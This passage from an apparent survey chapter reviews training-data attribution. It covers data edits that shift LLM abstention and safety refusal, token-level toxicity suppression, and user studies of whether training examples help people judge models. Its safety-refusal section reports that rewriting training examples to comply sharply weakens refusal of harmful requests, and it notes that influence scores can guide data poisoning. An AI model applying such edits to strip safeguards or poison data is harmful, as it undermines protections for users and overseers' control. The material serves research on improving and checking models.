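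They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 examples. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) with the highest influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the lowest. One of the "helpful" examples pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. One of the "harmful" examples pairs a question about whether two obscure pieces of music are similar with a confident comparison.

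They then retrained each model with one set deleted, doubled in weight or rewritten. To encourage abstention, they replaced each response with one of 80 ways of declining to answer. To discourage it, they used one of 20 stock phrases agreeing to comply.

Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted from the influence scores. Other weights produced no consistent pattern, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Rewriting examples both raised and lowered abstention as intended, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, after rewriting to encourage abstention.

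| Model | No change | 1,600 random examples | 1,600 "helpful" examples | 1,600 "harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples beat rewriting random ones in every case, by 1.9 to 15.6 percentage points. In three of the four models, rewriting the "harmful" examples gave a larger gain than rewriting the "helpful" ones, probably because many harmful examples answer questions that the model should decline, and rewriting them replaces those answers with refusals. A "helpful" example may already contain a refusal, in which case rewriting it changes less.

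### Whether influence is needed to choose the examples

On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues compared influence with eight other ways of choosing which examples to rewrite, including TRAK, loss, gradient length, the plain product of gradients and random choice. Influence had the largest lasting effect in both directions. Ranking by the size of the influence while ignoring its sign worked about as well for encouraging abstention, but most other methods had effects much closer to that of random choice.

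The most interesting competing method chose examples with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal states whether a question is unanswerable. These examples worked well for discouraging abstention, especially early in training, but added little for encouraging it. Luo and colleagues think this is because many of the examples already had abstaining responses.

That explanation suggests a stronger baseline that the comparison doesn't include, which is to use a language model to find the unanswerable questions that received an answer, then rewrite those examples. This would need no gradients. If it worked as well, the experiment would still show that rewriting helps, but influence scores would add little.

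The scores transfer between models to some extent. The lists for the two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their "helpful" examples and 49.5% of their "harmful" ones. When Luo and colleagues used the smallest model's lists to edit the other three, rewriting the listed examples still generally worked better than rewriting randomly chosen ones. A developer could therefore try computing the scores on a small model first.

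### The same test on safety refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with 300 harmful requests as queries. HarmBench and the harmful part of WildJailbreak measure how well the model resists such requests, and XSTest checks whether it is too cautious about harmless ones. Higher is better in every column. "Helpful" examples are those with the highest influence on refusal.

| Change | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
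|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Double the weight of "helpful" examples | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Delete "harmful" examples | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |

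According to the influence scores, the last two changes should have strengthened refusal, but they weakened it slightly on both refusal benchmarks. Rewriting had the intended effect, but the influence ranking mattered less for weakening safety than for strengthening it. On WildJailbreak, putting compliant responses in random examples weakened safety almost as much as putting them in influential ones.

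The refusing model's XSTest score halved, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. But the score fell to exactly the same level when they rewrote the same examples so that they complied, so over-refusal can't be the only cause of a low score. Someone would have to read the model's answers to find out what went wrong in each case.

### Suppressing tokens instead of deleting documents

The size of the unit of training data a developer changes also matters. Coalson and colleagues tried to make language models less toxic by finding the pretraining text responsible. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. They then ranked the training documents by influence on a large set of toxic completions, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model from scratch.

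Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced toxicity by 33%, but also raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 21% and lowered accuracy at predicting a passage's last word by 13%.

A whole document can be too large a unit for finding or removing toxic text. Suppose 20 of a document's 1,000 tokens are toxic and score 5 each, while the other 980 score −0.1 each. The total is 100 − 98 = 2, so the document ranks low and stays in the training set. If it did rank high, deleting it would also remove 980 ordinary tokens that help the model learn to write.

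IF-Guide, the method that Coalson and colleagues developed, therefore scores each token separately:

1. Subtract each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, so that common words and punctuation don't score highly.
2. Mark the top 1% of tokens.
3. Rank documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score.
4. Work down this ranking, selecting the marked tokens and one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of all tokens.
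5. Train a model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

With p as the probability that the model gives to each token, the training loss becomes

**loss = −Σ log p (ordinary tokens) + λ · Σ log p (selected tokens)**

Ordinary training corresponds to λ = −1. Setting λ = 0 removes the selected tokens as targets but keeps them as context. IF-Guide uses λ = 1, which gives the selected tokens a negative weight, so the model learns to avoid them.

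The table shows toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. The filtering column gives results for a simpler method that replaced documents a toxicity classifier had flagged.

| Model | Ordinary training | Documents filtered by classifier | IF-Guide | Rise in perplexity with IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.054 | 4% |
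| Pythia-410M | 0.575 | 0.334 | 0.085 | 5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.357 | 0.065 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.085 | 29% |

IF-Guide reduced this measure by a factor of 7 to 10, and the average score of the most toxic completion by a factor of 4 to 5.5. These figures may overstate the method's effect, because the same classifier was used to choose the queries and to measure toxicity. With a second classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotypes, the reductions on the same prompts were only by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. Part of that difference may be because subtle toxicity is harder to remove.

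Tests on Pythia-410M help separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of penalising them. Ignoring the selected tokens lowered toxicity probability from 0.575 to 0.26, which was better than filtering whole documents. Penalising them lowered it to 0.09. When the penalty included two neighbours on each side instead of one, toxicity probability rose to 0.45, probably because the penalty then covered too much harmless text.

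Negative weights can also make training unstable. In the five-point fit, giving the outlier a weight of −1 produces a slope of 10.8. At −1.2, the total curvature is zero, so there is no best slope. When Coalson and colleagues raised λ above 1, the language model began to repeat tokens endlessly.

Matlin and colleagues read these results as a mismatch between the unit of attribution and the unit of intervention. They also note that the tests on different models reused the same token positions in the same text, so it is unclear whether whatever marks these tokens as toxic would carry over to new text, or whether the method beats a simple token classifier given the compute needed for influence scores.

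### From a tiny change of weight to a large edit

An influence score describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, and a real edit can differ from that in several ways.

Deleting 1,600 examples takes each one's weight all the way to zero, and the deletions interact. Adding up 1,600 separate scores ignores this, as it did with the two copies of the outlier. The score also measures the probability of particular answers, such as a stock refusal. A model could give that refusal a higher probability and still never choose it, so a score that predicts the loss correctly may not predict behaviour well.

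Rewriting an example goes further, because it replaces the gradient on which the example's score depends. The score for a response that describes two pieces of music contains no information about the gradient of its replacement, "I can't answer that". Matlin and colleagues note more generally that removing, reweighting and replacing examples raise different questions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

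A developer can recalculate the scores with the new responses before retraining. Luo and colleagues did this at the end of ordinary fine-tuning, keeping the target gradient and the curvature fixed. The influence of the rewritten examples on abstention rose, and the "harmful" group's scores changed from negative to positive. The new scores are a sensible check on the direction of an edit, but they are still local estimates, and only retraining shows the size of the effect.

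The success of rewriting therefore doesn't show that the original predictions were accurate. In these experiments, influence scores were good at finding training examples where a new response would matter, but bad at predicting the effect of giving the old response more or less weight.

### Checking for side effects

Editing a few thousand examples can change much more than the target behaviour, so the first thing to check is whether the model now makes the opposite mistake. Luo and colleagues' edited models abstained on more unanswerable questions, but also on more answerable ones. In the worst case, the share of Qwen's abstentions that were wrong rose from 25% to 36%. Luo and colleagues call the overall penalty minor, which seems to understate the problem for a model that people use to get answers.

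Luo and colleagues also tested whether the edit spread to related behaviour. A model should also abstain from questions that lack necessary context, but they had left these out of the target. On these questions, rewriting influential examples did no better than rewriting random ones, and often did worse. This is useful for narrow edits, but a developer who wanted the model to recognise every kind of unanswerable question would need a wider set of queries.

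After the abstention edits, OLMo2-1B's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to 36.2%. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 35.5%, so the drop probably comes from the rewriting itself and not the choice of examples. Scores on three other tests of general ability, covering common sense and science, changed by about 1 percentage point or less.

Applying IF-Guide's penalty during pretraining raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity by 29%, more than the 21% rise that made document deletion unattractive for Pythia-160M. When Coalson and colleagues applied the penalty while fine-tuning pretrained models, perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%, and toxicity probability still fell by a factor of 4 to 8. Fine-tuning also takes far less compute, so it is the better place to start.

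Matlin and colleagues recommend judging all these results together against limits set in advance, so that a change is rejected if it improves the target but causes an unacceptable loss elsewhere. The results should include safety tests, not least because the same influence scores can be used to guide data poisoning.

Some side effects appear only in later training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are harder to train to handle toxic requests. Its own experiments filtered tokens to remove capabilities instead of toxicity, and the filtered models responded better to refusal training than an unfiltered one. A developer who edits pretraining data should therefore repeat the checks after the final stage of training.

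## Whether seeing training examples helps people judge a model

A developer can test an explanation by editing the training data and retraining, but most people who use a model can't. They see a prediction, perhaps with a few training examples, and have to decide whether to follow it. Poché and colleagues called the value of influential examples for trustworthiness "unclear" and asked for user studies. Some exist, but few used influence, and they measured different things.

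### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

The studies measure three main outcomes:

- **Stated trust** is what people report on a rating scale.
- **Agreement** is the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the model's prediction.
- **Appropriate reliance** means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Only appropriate reliance, which means following right predictions and rejecting wrong ones, shows that people judge the model better. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 predictions right. Without explanations, people follow 70 of the right predictions and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 76 of the right predictions and 16 of the wrong ones. Agreement with the model rises from 80% to 92%, and people may well report more trust, but they make 80 good decisions in both cases because they follow 6 more right predictions and reject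 6 fewer wrong ones.

Final accuracy can mislead too, because anyone who is worse than the model at the task gains by copying it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore asked people for an answer, showed them the model's answer, and let them change their own. They then calculated two measures that earlier researchers had proposed:

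**relative AI reliance = (switched to the model's right answer) / (person wrong at first, model right)**

**relative self-reliance = (kept their own right answer) / (person right at first, model wrong)**

Someone who always adopts the model's answer scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse. So an explanation that only makes people more willing to switch raises the first score and lowers the second. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives a discrimination score, which is 0 for both of these people and 100 for someone who always makes the right choice.

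### Influential examples and stated trust

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, showed people training examples ranked by influence functions. The 22 participants, mostly researchers and students, played the manager of a water company. In each task they learned that a model had predicted a pipe would fail within a year, and decided whether to replace it. One model was 90% accurate and the other 55%, and the researchers stated the model's accuracy at the start of each task.

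Participants then saw the ten training pipes with the highest influence on the prediction, the ten with the lowest, both sets or neither. A chart showed each pipe as a line across its age, size, length and failure record, with thicker lines for higher influence. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

Participants trusted the 90% model significantly more when they saw the top ten pipes, or both sets, than when they saw no examples. They also trusted it more with the top ten than with the bottom ten. For the 55% model, the examples made no significant difference to trust.

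This doesn't mean that the examples helped people spot the weak model, because participants already knew which model was weak, and anyone who has just read "55%" has reason to doubt the prediction whichever example pipes they see next. Showing that people detected errors would require comparing their responses to right and wrong predictions from the same model, and Zhou and colleagues don't report this. With only 22 participants, the lack of a significant difference for the weak model is also poor evidence that the examples had no effect on trust in it.

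The bottom ten are also hard to interpret. The researchers ranked the pipes from highest to lowest influence and described the bottom ones as the least similar to the pipe in question. But if the scores kept their signs, the bottom pipes would be the ones that counted most strongly against the prediction, not the ones that had no effect on it.

The researchers also recorded skin conductance and pulse. Some readings were lower when participants saw both sets of pipes for the accurate model, and the paper proposes using such signals as indicators of trust. Like ratings, these signals can't show whether the trust is deserved.

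### Examples that can only support the prediction

A much larger study tested whether examples help people catch mistakes. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people on a crowdsourcing site to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Each person classified ten photos alone, then ten with help from an image network, then ten alone again. Half of the photos in each set were hard, meaning the network gave the right species a probability below 80%.

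Each of the six groups had 200 participants and received a different kind of help. Two groups saw concept-based explanations, which marked typical image patches as relevant or irrelevant. Two others saw three training photos, chosen either by the similarity of their gradients or by representer points. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the network when it was wrong.

| Help with each photo | Agreement with wrong predictions |
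|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3% |
| Both, plus concepts (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| Both, plus concepts (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| Both, plus examples with similar gradients | 63.0% |
| Both, plus examples chosen by representer points | 69.1% |

People in every group were more accurate with the network's help, but explanations gave no clear gain in accuracy over the prediction alone. All four explanation groups also saw the network's confidence, so the fairest comparison is with people who saw the confidence but no explanation, who agreed with the network's mistakes 52.3% of the time. Training examples raised that rate by 11 and 17 percentage points, while concepts lowered it slightly.

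The researchers' choice of examples probably explains much of this. They showed only training photos that the network had classified as the same species as the new photo. If the network mistook one species for another, the participant saw three photos of the wrong species, all resembling the bee in the new photo. Such examples support every prediction, right or wrong. Representer points can also identify training examples that count against a prediction, but participants never saw any.

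This casts doubt on the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues, a common way of evaluating explanations. When a prediction is wrong, a method passes the test by showing a persuasive example of the wrong class. A method could therefore do well on the test and make users worse at noticing errors.

The extra agreement with mistakes didn't visibly lower people's accuracy, possibly because only some of the photos were misclassified. People may also have followed more of the correct predictions. And with three species to choose from, someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still pick the other wrong species. The paper gives no margins of error for the agreement rates, and all the photos came from a pool of 45, so a few unusually persuasive sets of examples could account for part of the difference in agreement.

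The help didn't teach people to identify bees either. In all six groups, accuracy on the last ten photos was about the same as on the first ten. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could have hidden some learning.

### More switching, but no better judgement

Casolin and colleagues measured reliance directly, with 274 people and 12 photos of birds. The model was right about seven of the photos, but the researchers told participants only that it was about as accurate as an average person. One group saw only the model's predictions. A second group also saw the important parts of each photo highlighted, a third also saw two similar training photos, and a fourth saw both kinds of explanation with the predictions.

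These examples were nearest neighbours, the training photos that the network represents most similarly to the new photo, rather than influential examples. The researchers showed them without labels. The last column of the table is the discrimination score, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Explanation | Accuracy before and after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Discrimination score |
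|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7%, 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% | 29.9 |
| Highlighted features | 61.4%, 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% | 16.8 |
| Examples | 58.1%, 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28.3 |
| Examples with highlighted features | 57.8%, 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23.1 |

People who saw training examples accepted more of the model's correct advice than people who saw no explanation, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers. The two groups had almost the same discrimination score. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the model without helping them judge when they should.

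The evidence that examples do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help. Self-reliance was significantly lower in the two groups that saw examples than in the group that saw no explanation. The rise in AI reliance was significant only when the comparison included the group that saw highlighted features, where AI reliance was lowest. The researchers entered 50% for participants who had no case of the relevant kind, which may also have made the groups look more alike than they were.

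In the second part of the study, people tried to guess the model's answer to four new photos from the explanation alone. When the model was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, meaning that both example photos showed the species the model had predicted, people who saw examples guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighted features. Two photos of the wrong species make the model's mistake easy to guess, but they also make it look well supported, so being able to predict a model's answer doesn't mean knowing whether to believe it.

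### Digits and leaves

Two studies from 2020 also used similar examples instead of influential ones, with opposite results. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) ran two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants saw handwritten digits with a network's classifications and rated the correctness of each classification from 1 to 5. Some also saw the three nearest training digits, based on the features that mattered for the network's classification. Others saw three unrelated digits, so both groups had the same amount to look at.

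When people saw the nearest digits, they rated wrong classifications as slightly more correct. The average rating of these classifications rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. Ratings of right classifications hardly changed. People still recognised the errors, which is unsurprising, since nearly everyone can read digits.

Ford and colleagues suggest that correctness ratings rose slightly because people gave the network credit for applying its training data consistently. When the network reads a six as a zero and the examples are zeros that look like sixes, a person can see where the mistake came from. The ratings alone don't show whether people saw the error and gave the network credit anyway, or failed to notice it.

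Explaining individual mistakes with training examples made those mistakes more acceptable to people, but it had no significant effect on their trust in the system as a whole. That trust depended much more on how many errors they saw.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) reported the most encouraging result in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* Their 33 participants, all staff at a research laboratory, decided whether to follow a classifier's identification of leaves from ten species. The classifier was right in 20 of the 27 main trials in each condition, so following it every time would have been the right decision 74% of the time.

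The explanations came from a graph that linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours in the classifier's internal representation. The method followed the links from the new leaf through leaves of the predicted species until it reached leaves of other species. It then showed participants leaves from both sides of that boundary, either as photos or as charts of 14 measurements.

With the explanations, people made a larger share of good decisions and followed a smaller share of the wrong recommendations. With photos, they also rejected fewer correct recommendations, and their decisions were nearly perfect. The charts helped less, although they showed the measurements the classifier used. An explanation can therefore reflect the model's workings more closely but be less useful to the reader.

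### Why examples helped with leaves but not with birds

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| Study | Could examples count against the prediction? | Other help in judging the image | Effect on judging the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiaburu and colleagues: bees | No | A reference photo of each species | More agreement with mistakes |
| Casolin and colleagues: birds | Rarely, and without labels | A reference photo of each species | More switching to right and wrong advice |
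| Ford and colleagues: digits | Rarely | Participants could already read digits | Mistakes rated slightly more correct |
| Yang and colleagues: leaves | Yes | One example of each species during training; feedback after every decision | More good decisions |

Only the leaf study routinely showed examples from competing classes. If the new leaf looked more like a hazel than like the predicted species, people might have a photo of a hazel to compare it with. This comparison gives them a reason to overrule the model, which they can't get from three photos of the predicted species.

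But the leaf explanations may also have worked as an identification guide. A participant could ignore the classifier, find the most similar leaf in the display and read off its species. In the bee and bird studies, everyone had reference photos, so additional photos gave them less new information. The leaf study's control condition had no pictures to compare, so it is impossible to tell whether people learned about the classifier or only about leaves.

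The feedback also makes the results harder to interpret. After each decision, participants learned whether the classifier had been right, so they could work out which kinds of explanation went with errors. In practice, users rarely find out so quickly, since a pipe manager may wait a year and a doctor may never learn the answer.

The effort of checking may matter too. Casolin and colleagues cite experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to check and when accuracy earned a reward. Comparing photos of leaves is quick, and the laboratory staff took part during paid working hours. The bee participants earned six US cents per set of tasks, which gave them little incentive to study three extra photos carefully.

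Earlier work is just as divided. Casolin and colleagues cite one study in which examples helped people identify wrong advice and another in which highlighted features, but not examples, helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence on explanations in general mixed. It points out that an explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning accurately, and that this accuracy then has to improve people's understanding. Retraining tests check only whether the explanation is accurate.

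### Faults that nobody suspects

Judging a model can also mean noticing that it relies on a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for an irrelevant reason. For example, if most scans of sick patients come from one hospital, a network may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have often helped people confirm a spurious signal they already suspected, but seem less useful for finding one they didn't expect. It extends this finding from highlighted features to rankings of training examples. This makes sense because ten influential scans from the same scanner also have many other things in common, such as the disease, the angle and the body part. Someone who suspects the scanner can check it at once, while someone who doesn't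 will probably see ten scans of sick patients and conclude that the network is working properly.

In their planted-rule experiment, Nematov and colleagues tested only the easier part of this problem, because they knew what to look for. The experiment did not test whether a reader without that knowledge would have noticed the pattern.

Recent attribution research still seldom asks people such questions. *LoRIF* (2026) evaluates whether its top-ranked examples are useful for human inspection by asking a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate their relevance to 1,000 queries per attributed model. These ratings are a reasonable way to compare search results, but they measure whether an example is on the same subject, as the highly relevant photos in the bee study were, not whether it helps anyone find an error.

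*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) suggests a signal that might help people judge a model's answers. It compares the influential training examples behind a right and a wrong answer from a model that answers questions about images. For the right answer, the examples matched the relevant part of the image. For the wrong one, they concentrated on something eye-catching that had misled the model. If this difference were common, people could learn to look for it. But the paper compares only two selected answers, and the researchers already knew which was wrong. The obvious next step would be to show people a mix of many such explanations, hide the correct answers and ask them to sort the explanations by whether the model was right.

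Training documents can serve other purposes for people who use chatbots. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) want attribution to help users check sources and avoid plagiarism, and to give writers credit. They present a framework instead of a user study, and note that commercial services don't disclose their training data. Unless that data is disclosed, outside users can't inspect the examples behind an answer, however good the attribution method is.

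### What developers ask for

Training examples may be more useful to developers than to end users, because developers can see and change the data. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who used or built machine-learning systems in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous driving. None had heard of training-data attribution.

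The four end users struggled to know when to trust their systems, the problem local explanations are supposed to solve. One used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar subjects and so couldn't tell whether its answers were right. A doctor wanted to see similar cases, but called an interest in training data "a luxury" there was no time for. The six developers already spent much of their time on data, and traced many failures to missing entries, wrong labels or outdated records.

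The researchers therefore concentrated on developers in a follow-up survey. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave 31 people with experience of building models a mock debugging tool. It showed an error by a bird classifier or a credit-scoring model, together with relevant training examples. Participants chose which information they would find most useful:

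- the effect of removing the examples, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight;
- the effect on the loss, on the probability of the right class or on the probability of the predicted class;
- between one and ten training examples to inspect.

Participants asked for ten examples in 64% of their choices and never asked for only one. They wanted an overview of the error, and a group of examples let them check whether their own theory about its cause was plausible. They chose removing examples and giving them extra weight just under 40% of the time each, and no action or measure had a statistically significant lead. Nobody chose the standard research question of how removing one example changes the loss.

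Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a preference for attribution to groups. The survey supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because a developer who wants to read ten examples doesn't necessarily want to know their joint effect. Ten was also the maximum, so some people might have preferred more. Still, the preference makes sense for data editing, which usually involves many examples.

Some participants also wanted to group the errors, since one misclassified bird may be a sign of a wider problem. This requires an explanation between local (one prediction) and global (the whole model), such as a ranking of training examples by their average influence on all the misclassified birds of one species.

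The survey recorded people's preferences. It didn't measure whether any setting helped them find the cause of an error, and the bee study shows that an explanation can be persuasive without being useful. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they recruited partly through their own contacts, and that a mock tool can't reproduce a developer's real work.

### An experiment to compare global and local explanations

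None of these studies shows users a global ranking or compares global with local explanations. Even Koh and Liang's spam experiment used a simulated inspector. A direct comparison should ask people to judge both individual predictions and the model as a whole, because the two kinds of explanation might help with different tasks.

To test whether seeing training examples helps people judge a model, researchers could train two bird classifiers, one on ordinary photos and the other on data in which most photos of one species carry a small watermark. The second classifier would tend to predict that species whenever the mark is present. The researchers should first confirm that retraining without the marked photos removes these errors, and that the marked photos appear in the rankings. Otherwise a disappointing result could be due to the scores rather than the readers.

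Half the people in each group would work with the sound classifier and half with the faulty one. The five groups would see different material beside each prediction:

| Group | Labelled training photos shown with each prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | None |
| Look-alikes | The six most similar photos according to a separate network |
| Local | The three photos that most support the prediction and the three that count most against it |
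| Random | Six photos chosen at random |
| Global | The next six photos from the self-influence ranking |

The local scores must use the loss on the predicted label, because a user doesn't yet know the correct one. The look-alikes are used to test whether attribution adds anything to an ordinary identification guide, and the random photos are used to test whether the global ranking adds anything.

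The procedure would be:

1. Give everyone one reference photo of each species, and don't state the classifier's accuracy.
2. Show 24 new photos, of which the classifier gets 14 right and 10 wrong.
3. For each photo, record the person's own answer, show the prediction and the group's material, and record the final answer. Give no feedback.
4. Afterwards, ask people to estimate the classifier's accuracy on several kinds of photo, including those with a watermark, and to say which kinds it shouldn't handle.
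5. Compare these estimates with the classifier's real accuracy on a large set of held-back photos.

The main outcomes would be the discrimination score for single predictions and the error in people's accuracy estimates for the whole model. Stated trust and agreement are also worth recording, mainly to see whether they rise without any improvement in judgement. The non-faulty classifier is included to detect false alarms, since people who distrust every model would also reject the faulty one.

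If the usual division of labour between local and global explanations is right, the local group should have the highest discrimination score and the global group the most accurate estimates. If the local group does no better than the look-alike group, people are benefiting from labelled photos rather than from attribution. The local group might instead do best on both tasks, because repeatedly seeing a watermark in the explanations could reveal the fault.

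The bird study gives an idea of the necessary size. Each reliance measure had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points among people who saw examples. If the two vary independently, the discrimination score has a standard deviation of about 42. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points, while allowing for four comparisons between groups, the experiment would need

**2 · (2.50 + 0.84)² · (42/15)² ≈ 175 people per group**

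or 875 in total. This is fewer than took part in the bee study.

Developers need a different task, because their job is to repair the model. Each could receive several faulty classifiers in varying order, some with a local ranking, some with a global one and some with only a list of errors. For each classifier, they would have a fixed time to name the cause of the errors and propose a change to the data. The researchers would then make the change, retrain with several seeds and count how many errors it removes and adds on new photos. Comparing each developer's results across the classifiers would need far fewer people than comparing separate groups, which matters when the participants are specialists.
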